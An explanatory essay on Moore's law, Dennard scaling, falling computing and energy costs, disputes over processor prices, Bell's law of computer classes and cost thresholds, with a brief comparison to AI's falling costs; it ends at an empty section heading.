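# Moore's Law, Pervasive Computing and the Comparison with AI

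## Moore's law and the argument built on it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on the most economical computer chip doubles regularly, at first every year and later about every two years. Gordon Moore made the observation in 1965, when he was head of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. He later co-founded Intel. An advanced chip held about sixty components in 1965 and holds billions today. Over the same decades, computers went from machines that needed their own room to devices that most people carry in a pocket.

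A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A signal at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Transistors wired together can store, compare and add numbers. About 170 are enough for the part of a computer that does arithmetic, as the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt notes in the *Appendix* to a series of essays on scale, and a few thousand make a whole microprocessor. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, on which a factory makes many transistors and their connections together. Hutcheson, in *Moore's Law*, credits Robert Noyce with seeing that the planar process, a manufacturing technique, could wire transistors, capacitors and resistors on a single base. Moore's word "component" covers all of these parts. Later versions of the law usually count only transistors, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks points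 out that chips generally have many more components than transistors.

### The cheapest size of chip

In 1965 chips were a military product. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that they cost significantly more than the same circuits built from separate parts. Sceptics argued that they always would, because the yield, the share of chips that work, would be too low. Factories made single transistors at yields of 10 to 20 percent. If one transistor in five works and a circuit needs eight, the chance that all eight work is 0.2 to the eighth power, or less than three in a million. This calculation was wrong because it assumed that transistors fail independently. Ordinary integrated circuits had already reached yields comparable with those of single devices.

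That last report comes from Moore (1965), *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, a short article for the trade magazine *Electronics*, which had asked for a ten-year forecast. Its central idea is a curve relating the cost per component to the number of components on a chip. Every chip needs a package, which in 1965 cost far more than the silicon inside it. A package costs about the same whether the chip has five components or twenty, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But a bigger circuit also has more places for a flaw, and one flaw can ruin the whole chip. The cost per component is lowest at the size beyond which the falling yield outweighs the savings on packaging, and it rises again after that.

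A toy model makes the shape easier to see. Suppose each attempt at a chip costs a fixed sum F, and each component works with probability p, independently of the rest. A chip with n components then works with probability pⁿ, and the cost per working component is

F / (n × pⁿ)

which is lowest when n is about 1/(1 − p). If 98 percent of components work, the cheapest chip has about 50 of them. If 99.9 percent work, it has about 1,000. Moore used no such formula, and real defects are not independent, but the model shows how a small gain in reliability can move the cheapest size a long way.

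Those two sizes are Moore's own. He estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip in 1965. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make, and 65,000 by 1975. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, derives the tenfold fall in cost by assuming that packaging costs the same for every chip. The numbers don't quite fit, because spreading a constant cost over twenty times as many components would cut the cost per component twentyfold. Taken literally, Moore's forecast allows the cost of making a finished chip to double.

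The forecast was therefore about the cheapest chip, which was not necessarily the largest one a factory could make. A manufacturer can always add more components, but doing so lowers the yield, according to Semiconductor Digest. The forecast also did not depend on making components smaller. Moore calculated that 65,000 components would fit on a quarter of a square inch of silicon at the spacing already in use, and he wrote that improving the yield needed no new science, "only the engineering effort". His article mentions home computers and portable communicators in a single sentence.

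### Doubling every year, then every two

The figure for 1975 came from a straight line. Moore had drawn it through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, on a graph where each step up the vertical axis doubles the number of components. The line began in 1959 with a single transistor. By 1965 it had reached a device in Fairchild's laboratory with about sixty components, close to six doublings, since 2⁶ is 64. Ten more yearly doublings give

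64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536

and that is the forecast of 65,000. The starting point differs slightly from the 50 of the cost curve because the curve shows the cheapest size, while the line ends at an actual device.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi objects to this step because Moore starts with estimates of the cheapest size, then switches to chips that existed or were on the way and treats them as if they were the cheapest. From the two cost curves for past years, Tuomi estimates that the cheapest size was about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965. That is a doubling roughly every fifteen and a half months. Ten more years at that rate gives about 11,000 components, a sixth of Moore's figure. These are rough readings of a sketchy graph, but they show how much the forecast depended on the choice of data.

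Small differences in the doubling interval matter because the growth compounds. Doubling every two years for 50 years gives 25 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 33 million (2²⁵).

| Doubling interval | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,024 times | about 1.1 quadrillion times |
| 18 months | about 100 times | about 11 billion times |
| 24 months | 32 times | about 33 million times |

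By 1975 the yearly doubling seemed to have held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its sources to see whether it could last. Since 1959, chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these explained a factor of 640 out of a total of about 65,000. Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. He thought chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but that cleverness would add perhaps only another factor of four, because the newest memory design had almost no wasted space left to remove. He therefore lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years, beginning around 1980.

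The reasoning holds up when checked. Cleverness had supplied between six and seven of the sixteen doublings. Without it, about nine doublings remain over sixteen years, or one about every 21 months. Moore later explained that he had rounded the share of cleverness up to half, which lengthens the doubling time from one year to two. The data behind the decomposition are less reliable. Tuomi points out that the chip at the end of the curve was a memory of 16,384 bits, which the graph places at about 32,000 components, while the calculation uses 64,000.

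Moore also got the timing wrong. He predicted that the slowdown was five years away because he knew that Intel had larger memories of the same design nearly ready. But these memories turned out to be vulnerable to radiation from the packaging material, which could erase stored bits. Intel dropped the line after its first product, and Moore recalled that the growth rate changed right away.

The popular figure of 18 months is not Moore's. "I never said 18 months," he told the Los Angeles Times for *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015), which traces the figure to a rough calculation by an Intel colleague, Dave House. Flamm gives a different origin, which may also be true. Memory chips quadrupled in capacity about every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months, midway between Moore's two forecasts.

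The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) finds that transistor counts doubled about every 24 months over forty years, judging by Intel's processors. Tuomi argues that the law was never valid in any of its common forms. He cites a graph Moore published in 1979, on which most of Intel's then-recent chips had between a tenth and a thousandth of the components that the curve allowed. The disagreement is largely about which chips to count. A two-year doubling describes leading processors fairly well over several decades, but it is a poor description of chips in general.

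The pace has now slowed even for leading processors. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) presents transistor counts from 1975 to 2025, taken from a new database built with colleagues at MIT, and concludes that the trend is "definitely slowing" against a two-year doubling. Intel maintains in its *Press Kit* that the pace continues, but its goal of a trillion transistors is for a package, which can hold several chips. The Belgian research centre imec has also been adjusting how it measures progress. Shilov (2026) reports in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* that imec now gives more weight to the size of cells, the small standard blocks of transistors from which designers assemble a chip.

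No law of nature required this pace, and the Computer History Museum calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore gave an example. Manufacturers noticed that they were introducing a new generation of technology every three years, and each then tried to get ahead of its rivals by doing it in two, so the shrinking sped up. Tuomi doubts that the law drove anything, and credits unusual economic conditions in which the industry could keep supplying more than its users had asked for. Moore's example is good evidence that expectations affected the pace in that period, but it doesn't show how fast the industry would have moved without a well-known trend to follow.

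### Density, speed and cost

In 2006 Moore remarked that people had attached his name to nearly any exponential change in technology. Tuomi writes that in the 1980s the law referred to the number of transistors on a chip, by the early 1990s to processor power, and later that decade to how much computing a fixed sum buys. These are separate quantities, so a forecast for one doesn't apply to the others.

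Moore wrote about density, though the term is imprecise. He counted components per chip, which can rise because chips get bigger as well as because components are packed more tightly.

Chip speed rose along with transistor density for about three decades, because smaller transistors could switch faster without producing more heat per unit of area. This rule, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistor counts kept rising afterwards, but clock speeds levelled off.

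Cost needs an equation, and Flamm supplies one:

cost per component = (processing cost per area of silicon × area of the chip) / components per chip

Moore's law describes only the denominator of that fraction. If chips held more components only because they were much larger, each component might well cost more. Cost per component fell because the numerator grew more slowly than the denominator. In Flamm's simplified case, a new generation arrives every three years with four times as many components per chip. Each component takes up half the area, so the chip only doubles in size. If processing a given area of silicon costs the same as before, the cost per component halves, a fall of 21 percent a year. Intel includes this result in its definition of the law, a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", and so assumes something that needs explaining.

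Buyers also care about price-performance, the amount of computation a given sum of money buys. It depends on the cost and speed of the components and on how well the designer uses them.

### Changes of kind

If a company replaces its computer with a faster one, a payroll run that used to take all night might finish by early evening, but the employees still get the same pay on the same day. Mobile phones changed how friends arrange to meet, rather than speeding up the old way of doing it. Friends used to agree on a time and a place before anyone left home, and whoever was late kept the rest waiting. Now they set out with a vague plan and settle the details on the way.

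The second case is a qualitative change, in which what is done or who does it changes, rather than just the speed or cost. The boundary can be hard to place, because doing something much faster or more cheaply sometimes changes what is done. For example, if payroll runs became almost free, a company might start paying people by the day. Steinhardt's *Appendix* gives a real example from computing. When each program took a long time to run, people could manage the queue by hand. Faster machines made that impractical, but also had spare capacity to run software that managed the queue, which is how operating systems arose.

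The most important change here is the arrival of pervasive computing, also called ubiquitous computing, in which computing is always present in everyday objects and activities rather than confined to a machine people go to. The idea goes back to Mark Weiser of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, who wrote in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear." His model was writing, which people read all day on labels and street signs without feeling that they are using a technology.

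Some people use the history of computing to predict the effects of artificial intelligence. For a long time cheaper transistors mostly made existing calculations faster and cheaper, but their largest effects came from new uses that the earlier ones gave little reason to expect. AI is also getting cheaper quickly, so it too may have its largest effects outside the tasks it speeds up today. Steinhardt similarly argues in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) that cheaper storage and computing have already qualitatively changed AI's methods and abilities several times, so researchers should expect it to happen again. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compares AI with the transistor in *Three Observations* (2025) and expects it to spread into almost every part of the economy. He says the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year and calls this "unbelievably stronger"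 than Moore's law, which he takes to be a doubling every 18 months. He is comparing a fall in price with a law that Moore stated as a count of components.

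## How smaller transistors made computing cheap

For about three decades Dennard scaling let engineers make transistors smaller and faster without making chips hotter, and each transistor became cheaper too.

### Shrinking everything at once

A typical transistor on a chip has a channel of silicon between two terminals, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin layer of insulator. A voltage on the gate attracts electrons into the channel, which lets current flow. The transistor counts as off when the gate voltage is below a certain level, called the threshold.

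Shortening only the channel stops the transistor from switching properly, because the drain's electric field then reaches under the gate and lowers the threshold voltage. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) solved this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* by shrinking everything together. They divided the voltages and every length, including the thickness of the insulator, by a factor k. They multiplied by k the concentration of the impurities that control how silicon conducts. An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so it stays the same when both are divided by k, and the electrons move as fast as before.

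| Quantity | How it follows | Change | If k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | length × width | 1/k² | 1/25 |
| Current | same flow per unit of width, in a narrower channel | 1/k | 1/5 |
| Capacitance (charge needed per volt) | area / insulator thickness | 1/k | 1/5 |
| Switching delay | capacitance × voltage / current | 1/k | 1/5 |
| Power per transistor | voltage × current | 1/k² | 1/25 |
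| Energy per switching operation | power × delay | 1/k³ | 1/125 |
| Power per unit area | power / area | 1 | unchanged |

A designer could therefore fit k² times as many transistors into the same area and run each one k times faster without making the chip hotter. If power per unit area did not stay constant, adding more and more transistors would eventually melt the chip, as The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out.

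Dennard and colleagues tested the case of k = 5 by building transistors of both sizes. After they rescaled the voltages and currents by five, the measured curves were very similar. They attributed the exact match in current to luck, since they weren't sure of the channel lengths. They also warned that wires don't benefit in the same way. A thinner wire has more resistance, so a signal takes as long to cross the shrunken wire as the original.

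*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) reports that each new generation of manufacturing made the smallest features about 30 percent narrower. That halves the area of a transistor and allows the clock signal that paces a processor's steps to run about 40 percent faster. Twice as many transistors at 1.4 times the speed can perform nearly three times as many switching operations per second for the same power.

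Shrinking transistors made each one cheaper because factories process silicon by the wafer, a disc that holds many chips, and the cost of processing a given area rose only slowly. Flamm reports an increase of 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998, partly offset by a falling share of defective chips. Factories also occasionally switched to larger wafers, which cut the cost per area sharply. If the cost per area stays constant, a transistor's cost falls 21 percent a year when its area halves every three years, and 29 percent a year when it halves every two.

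### Leakage and the end of faster clocks

A transistor still leaks a little current when its gate voltage is below the threshold. This leakage drops exponentially as the voltage falls further, but the 1974 paper identified the rate of that drop as one property that does not scale. The rate depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size. At room temperature, the gate voltage must fall by at least 60 millivolts to cut the leakage by a factor of ten.

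Suppose the threshold is 360 millivolts. With the gate at zero, the current can be a million times smaller than at the threshold, because 360 is six steps of 60. If k is 2, the threshold falls to 180 millivolts, and the current is only a thousand times smaller. This leakage hardly matters for one transistor, but by the early 2000s processors had tens of millions of them, all leaking even when idle. The insulator under the gate had also become so thin that current leaked through it.

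Designers could no longer lower the threshold much. Lowering the supply voltage anyway would have made the transistors switch more slowly, so by the mid-2000s voltages had almost stopped falling. Switching a transistor takes energy proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors by a factor of k reduces this energy only by a factor of k, while the number of transistors per unit area still rises by k². Heat per unit area then rises by k if the clock speed stays the same. If the clock speeds up by k as it used to, heat per unit area rises by k², which means it doubles in one ordinary generation.

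Flamm dates the stall in clock speeds to 2003 or 2004, when higher speeds began to need expensive cooling. For years afterwards, Intel's fastest processors ran at about 4 gigahertz, or 4 billion ticks a second. Flamm also measured the effect on desktop processors using benchmarks, which are standard programs for comparing computers. On benchmarks that run a single task with whole-number arithmetic, performance grew by 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, 33 percent in the early 2000s and 17 percent from 2005 to 2016. Performance doubles in a year and a half at the first rate and in more than four years at the last.

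Transistors were still getting smaller and cheaper, so designers used them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Recent designs have 16, 32 or more, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But extra cores help only if programmers can divide the work. If 90 percent of a program can run in parallel, 16 cores speed it up by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/16) = 6.4

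and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. This limit is Amdahl's law. Before the mid-2000s old programs ran faster on every new processor, but now somebody had to rewrite them to get most of the gain.

Heat limited this approach too, because each generation raised the heat per unit area even at a constant clock speed. As a result, a chip could not run all its cores at full speed. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon", and Flamm cites a projection that it would reach half the chip by 2018.

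Specialised chips can do more computing with a limited amount of power. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching instructions and moving data around. A chip designed for one kind of work can apply a single instruction to many numbers and use less precise arithmetic where precision isn't needed. *Advancing Computing's Foundation of US Industry & Society* (Conte, Foster and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of AI, where trained models can run on integers of only a few bits. It also notes that such chips don't speed up existing software. Graphics processors became the most important specialised chips because the parallel arithmetic that draws images also trains neural networks.

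### What a calculation costs

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist Nordhaus (2007), contains the longest record of computing costs. He gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, including mechanical calculators, and compared them with a person using pencil and paper. One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The cost of a calculation includes running costs and a share of the machine's price, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year. Nordhaus had to use different tests for different periods, judging the oldest machines mostly by how fast they added and the newest by benchmarks with tasks such as image recognition and chess.

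Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion after adjusting for inflation, and by a factor of 73 trillion relative to wages. The yearly declines below are converted from the logarithmic rates that Nordhaus uses.

| Period | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|
| Late 19th century to 1900–1939 | 1% |
| 1900–1939 to 1940s | 5% |
| 1940s to 1950s | 32% |
| 1950s to 1960s | 35% |
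| 1960s to 1970s | 27% |
| 1970s to 1980s | 25% |
| 1980s to 1990s | 52% |
| 1990s to 2000–2006 | 45% |

The cost of computing began to fall steeply in the 1940s, when computers used vacuum tubes, more than a decade before the first integrated circuit. Moore's law therefore explains how computing kept getting cheaper, but not how the decline started. Costs also fell more slowly in the two decades after the first chip than in the two decades before it.

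The estimates for early machines are rough, and some differ by a factor of three, but that matters little when the series spans a factor of seven trillion. A more serious problem is that the series counts every calculation equally, though users value some more than others. It also leaves out the cost and benefits of software and networks.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) covers more recent years and includes new types of chip as well as cloud computing, where customers rent computers over the internet. It found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, although the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s, about a decade after clock speeds levelled off.

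### Energy

Portable computers also had to use less energy. Koomey (2010), in *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, divided the number of calculations a computer makes in an hour at full load by the electricity it uses in that hour. He took many of the speeds from Nordhaus and found old machines to measure. From 1946 to 2009, the number of calculations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.6 years. With each doubling, a battery of the same size would last twice as long for a fixed amount of computing.

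The pace has since slowed. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time, now out*, Koomey reanalysed the same data and found that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. He links the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. These figures are for computers running at full capacity, but most personal devices are idle most of the time. Koomey and a co-author from the chip maker AMD, which supplied the data, found that efficiency in typical use improved faster between 2008 and 2016.

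Gains in supercomputers' energy efficiency have slowed to a similar pace. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) found that the best efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) puts the record at 4.5 billion calculations per joule in late 2013 and 65 billion in 2023, a doubling about every two and a half years.

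Further gains may be harder. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, the best systems are approaching the minimum energy for today's kind of transistor, usually put at around 100 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per operation. But the record supercomputer of 2023 used about 15,000 femtojoules per calculation. The comparison is loose, since the larger figure covers a whole machine and the two kinds of operation may differ. Still, it suggests that better design of the rest of the machine could save a lot of energy even if transistors stop improving.

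### The dispute over processor prices

Official US statistics suggest a much more sudden change, with microprocessor prices falling by about 50 percent a year in the late 1990s but by only 3 percent a year between 2011 and early 2015. Economists disagree about whether this slowdown was real.

In *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015) think that most of the apparent slowdown in price declines was a measurement error. They believe the official index followed the price of each processor model over time. This method works if a manufacturer cuts the price of old models when better ones arrive, as Intel did until the early 2000s. By 2006, however, Intel mostly kept the prices of old models unchanged. Suppose a processor stays at $300, and a year later Intel releases one that is twice as fast for the same price. Buyers can now get twice the performance for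 their money, but an index that tracks the old model records no change.

They therefore used only the prices of newly introduced models and estimated statistically how price depends on benchmark performance. By this measure, prices fell by 43 percent a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official index fell by 8 percent a year. A revised version, *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017), puts the annual decline from 2009 to 2013 at 42 percent, compared with 6 percent in the official index.

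Flamm similarly analyzed Intel's price lists but controlled for many features of each processor, including its number of cores, memory and power consumption. He found that prices fell by only 3.5 percent a year from 2010 to 2014. He argues that controlling for performance alone is not enough, because other features also affect what a chip costs to make. To illustrate this, he simulated a market in which every processor became $10 cheaper to make and to buy. When he controlled only for speed, the estimated fall in price was $75.

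The simulation shows that this kind of error can be large, but its market is invented, so it can't show how large the error was for Intel. A rough check gives a figure between the two. In the benchmark results from both sides, the performance of Intel's desktop processors grew by 17 to 32 percent a year, depending on the test and the period. If new processors cost the same as the ones they replaced, the price of a unit of performance fell by about 15 to 24 percent a year. That is a clear slowdown from the 1990s, though smaller than the official index implies.

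Memory chips are easier to compare, since one bit of storage is much like another. Byrne and colleagues saw no clear slowdown in the decline of memory chip prices, and took this as a sign that the link between engineering progress and prices was intact. Flamm's data run a few years longer and do show a slowdown. The price of South Korea's exports of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by about 2 percent a year until 2016.

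### Why the trend lasted so long

Making a smaller transistor requires new optical equipment, materials and design software, and different companies supply them. A better machine for printing patterns on silicon is of little use if the chemicals it needs arrive two years later. A published schedule reduces this risk by letting each supplier know when the others plan to be ready. Its forecasts come true partly because everyone works towards them.

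In the early 1990s, the US research consortium SEMATECH sponsored an industry roadmap to speed up the introduction of new technology, which later became international. Flamm notes that new generations arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and then every two, and he thinks this coordination worked. Competition probably helped too. Around 1990, Intel was two or three years behind the leading memory makers, and it adopted a two-year cycle to catch up. Cheaper computers also made it cheaper to design the next generation of chips.

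Keeping to the schedule took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by researchers' wages. The 18-fold figure is approximate because some of that research went into other improvements. Companies could pay for the extra research because cheaper chips kept bringing in new customers.

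The cost of designing an advanced chip also rose, from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014, according to an estimate Flamm cites. By 2019 only Samsung, Intel and the Taiwanese company TSMC were still developing the most advanced methods of making processors.

### Whether Moore's law has ended

Transistor density is still rising, but no longer on a regular schedule. Intel took five years to move from its 2014 generation to the next, after keeping to a two-year cycle since the 1990s. TSMC began volume production of its "2-nanometre" process in late 2025, although such names are now labels for a generation and don't measure any part of the transistor. Nvidia's Blackwell processor for AI, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, but it joins two large pieces of silicon, so part of the growth in transistor counts comes from using more silicon.

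People who say that Moore's law is over often mean that transistors have stopped getting cheaper. The Next Platform's *Gordon Bell*, a 2024 obituary of the computer designer, treats the law as a statement about money and concludes that it has "run out of gas" because transistors are becoming more expensive even as density increases. Such complaints go back to about 2012, when several companies that design chips but outsource their manufacture said that their costs had stopped falling. In 2015, a director at Samsung's contract manufacturing business said that its newest process had raised the cost per transistor.

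Intel disagreed, and in 2015 it showed investors a chart in which its cost per transistor was falling faster than before. Flamm compared this chart with one from 2012 and found that Intel had changed the figures for earlier years. The 2012 chart showed the cost falling by about 30 percent a year in the early 2000s and more slowly after 2007, while the 2015 chart showed it falling by only 12 to 18 percent a year in the 2000s and faster after that. He suspects that Intel had switched from counting transistors on real chips to a theoretical measure of density. Intel's forecast for the next generation also assumed a launch in 2017. Using the actual launch date of 2019 reduces the predicted decline from 21 percent a year to about 10 percent.

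Both sides could still be right about their own costs, because the cost per transistor increasingly depends on how many chips a company sells. To make a new chip, a factory first needs a set of masks, the stencils for the chip's patterns. Flamm gives the cost of a set as $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million for the generation that Intel introduced in 2014. Spread over 5,000 wafers, the masks added about 4 percent to the cost of processing a wafer in 2001, and about a third in the later generation. For a product that needs only 500 wafers, the later masks would cost more than three times as much as the processing. A new process can therefore make transistors cheaper for a company with huge sales but more expensive for a smaller customer.

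Current costs are hard to check, since Intel seems to have published no new figures after 2017. The evidence indicates that density is growing more slowly than it did, and that the cost per transistor is falling much more slowly or, for some buyers, rising. Computation can still get cheaper, because designers can get more calculations out of each transistor, as they do in specialised chips.

Prices also depend on demand, and AI has pushed up the price of memory. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and the few companies that make it have shifted production towards memory for data centres. In December 2025 the US manufacturer Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers. The same month Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte model from $120 to $145 and blamed AI's demand for memory. A shortage like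 this can end when new factories open, so it doesn't show that memory has become more expensive to make.

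## How cheaper computing led to new kinds of use

### Two ways to spend a doubling

When the same money buys a chip with twice as many transistors, a computer maker can sell a faster machine at the same price, or a smaller and cheaper machine with the same performance. Gordon Bell, who designed minicomputers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), described both options in *Industry's evolutionary path*, a slide presentation from about 2005. If chips improve by 60 percent a year, after ten years a buyer can get about a hundred times the performance for the same money, or the old performance for about a hundredth of the price.

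As chips improve, manufacturers can make computers faster at the same price, which mostly speeds up old tasks for people who already have one. They can also make computers smaller and cheaper, which creates new kinds of machine and brings in people who couldn't afford the old ones or had no room for them. DEC's PDP-8 went on sale in 1965 for $18,000, when mainframes cost millions. DEC redesigned it about a dozen times, mainly to make it cheaper, and from 1975 its processor fitted on one chip. Customers used PDP-8s to control laboratory instruments and factory processes, and later as word processors.

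Established manufacturers usually hold the price constant. Bell (2007), in a draft of *Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes*, explains why with a calculation. Suppose a computer with a performance of 4 costs 1 unit to buy and another 3 to own. The owner gets 4/4 = 1 unit of performance per unit of total cost. If the next model is twice as fast for the same price, the ratio rises to 8/4 = 2. If it is no faster but its price is a quarter lower, the ratio rises only to 4/3.75 = 1.07.

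The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a doubling of performance against a price cut of only 25 percent. But halving the price would raise the ratio only to 1.14, and giving the computer away would raise it to 1.33. Existing customers therefore gain more from a faster computer than from a cheaper one, provided they can use the speed. They also have data that Bell values at 10 to 100 times the cost of the hardware, so they won't switch machines just to save a little money.

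Apple's Macintosh followed this pattern. It cost $2,495 in 1984 and had 128 kilobytes of memory. In 2007 a portable Macintosh with about 8,000 times as much memory cost $1,500. Software used up much of the improvement. Bell explains this with an industry joke that software is a gas and expands to fill its container.

### Bell's law

Bell groups computers into classes. A computer class consists of machines in one price range that share a programming environment, a network and a user interface. Bell's law holds that a new, cheaper class forms about once a decade and starts a new industry, and that cheaper classes eventually take over the work of more expensive ones. His slides give these prices:

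| Decade | Class | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Mainframes | millions of dollars |
| 1970s | Minicomputers | $10,000–100,000 |
| 1980s | Workstations and PCs | $10,000 |
| 1990s | PCs | $1,000 |
| 2000s | Pocket organisers and mobile phones | hundreds of dollars |
| 2010s (forecast) | Wireless sensors | $10 |

The published version, *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (Bell, 2008), describes several price paths. An established class keeps its price and gains performance. Manufacturers often add a sub-class at a fifth to a tenth of the price, which brings in more customers. Supercomputer makers build the largest machine that anyone will pay for. A new class begins with a "minimal" computer, the smallest one that is still useful.

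The timing depends on transistor density, which Bell says rises a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, a chip needs only a hundredth of the area to do what a chip did ten years earlier. By 2007 a useful processor core took fewer than 100,000 transistors, while the largest chips had over a billion. That ratio of 10,000 equals two decades of growth at Bell's rate. Designers could put such a core on a small, cheap chip and still have room for memory, a radio or sensors. Digital cameras, mobile phones and music players began this way.

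If density doubles only every two years, a hundredfold gain takes about thirteen years instead of ten. A new class of computer also needs new software, a network and companies willing to make something cheaper. Bell notes that Intel and AMD saw no market for cheaper processors with fewer transistors, so other companies established the lower-priced classes. Ninety-two companies competed in the minicomputer business, but by 2000 only IBM and Hewlett-Packard still made computers of that class.

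Cheaper classes of computer can take over from more expensive ones because computers are universal. With enough memory and the right connections, any computer can do the work of another. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, went into a desk calculator. Calculator makers normally had a special chip designed, but here engineers programmed a general-purpose chip to work as a calculator.

Cheap machines sell in larger numbers, which lowers their cost further. Bell estimates that costs fall by 10 to 15 percent each time the total number ever produced doubles. Cheap machines also improve faster than expensive ones, and users switch once the cheaper machine is good enough for what they do. When one cheap processor is too slow, designers can combine many. Computers with several microprocessors displaced older-style minicomputers around 1990 and mainframes around 1995.

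Cheaper computers did not completely replace mainframes. In 1995 Bell told readers of the magazine Computerworld that they could say goodbye to mainframes. The 2007 draft, however, says that the mainframe design IBM introduced in 1964 will survive indefinitely, because organisations have trillions of dollars' worth of software and data that depend on it.

Bell's law is less precise than Moore's. PCs occupy two rows of the table, and a new class of computer is easier to identify in hindsight than in advance. Still, Bell expected the phone to combine the camera, music player, map and wallet, and to become the main computer for billions of people, at a time when few phones could do much of this.

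Bell attributes the classes of computer that formed after 1971 mainly to rising transistor density. This weakens The Next Platform's argument that Bell's law can't run out as Moore's law has, because it is about whole systems rather than transistors. If small chips stop getting cheaper, new classes will need another source of savings. One possibility is to do the computing off the device. In *Moore's Law evolved the PC industry; Bell's Law disrupted it* (2014), Bell describes cloud computing as essential to the rise of phones and tablets.

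### Arithmetic for new purposes

Bell's law is about which machines appear, whereas *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016), is about what people do with them. They treat progress in semiconductors as a fall in the price of arithmetic and use it as a model for AI, which they see as a fall in the price of prediction.

Cheaper computing first lowered the cost of activities that already needed a lot of arithmetic, such as accounting and data analysis. People then applied it to problems that nobody had treated as arithmetic, such as photography. Film records a picture through a chemical reaction, while a digital camera measures the light at millions of points and stores the measurements as numbers, so brightening or copying the picture becomes a calculation. Compact discs store music in a similar way, with 44,100 measurements of the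 sound per second for each stereo channel.

Cheap arithmetic also changed the value of other goods. Demand rose for its complements (goods used with it), such as the other components of a digital camera, and fell for substitutes, such as the chemicals used in film.

The argument explains why people would want to turn an activity into arithmetic once arithmetic is cheap, but not which activities they will manage to convert, because that depends on invention. Photography, for example, needed a sensor that converts light into an electrical signal. No one has found a way to turn haircuts into arithmetic, even though arithmetic has become cheap. The argument's examples are also all successes chosen in hindsight, so they illustrate the mechanism without showing how often it works.

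### Cost thresholds

A cost threshold is the price below which a use that was possible but too expensive becomes worthwhile for many people. A small model shows how thresholds can turn a steady fall in price into a sudden rise in use. Suppose that a use is worth V to someone and needs q units of computation at a price of c each. It also needs other things, such as a battery, a screen and the user's time, which cost H in total. The use is worthwhile if V is greater than cq + H, which is the same as

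c < (V − H) / q

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is the value of the use per unit of computation, after subtracting the other costs.

Suppose computing has 100 possible uses, each worthwhile only when the price of a unit of computation is below a certain threshold. The threshold is above $64 for five uses, between $1 and $4 for ninety, and below $1 for the other five. Computation starts at $64 a unit and halves in price every two years. After eight years it costs $4, and still only five uses are worthwhile. Over the next four years the price falls to $1, and ninety more become worthwhile. Someone who had counted only the worthwhile uses during the first eight years would have concluded that cheaper computing made no difference.

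The price falls at the same rate throughout, so the number of uses jumps only because many thresholds are close together. If they were spread evenly, with as many between $32 and $64 as between $1 and $2, the number of uses would rise steadily. Thresholds are likely to be close together when people already have another way to do something, as they had film before digital cameras, because few people will pay much more than the old way costs.

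### Digital cameras and the price of film

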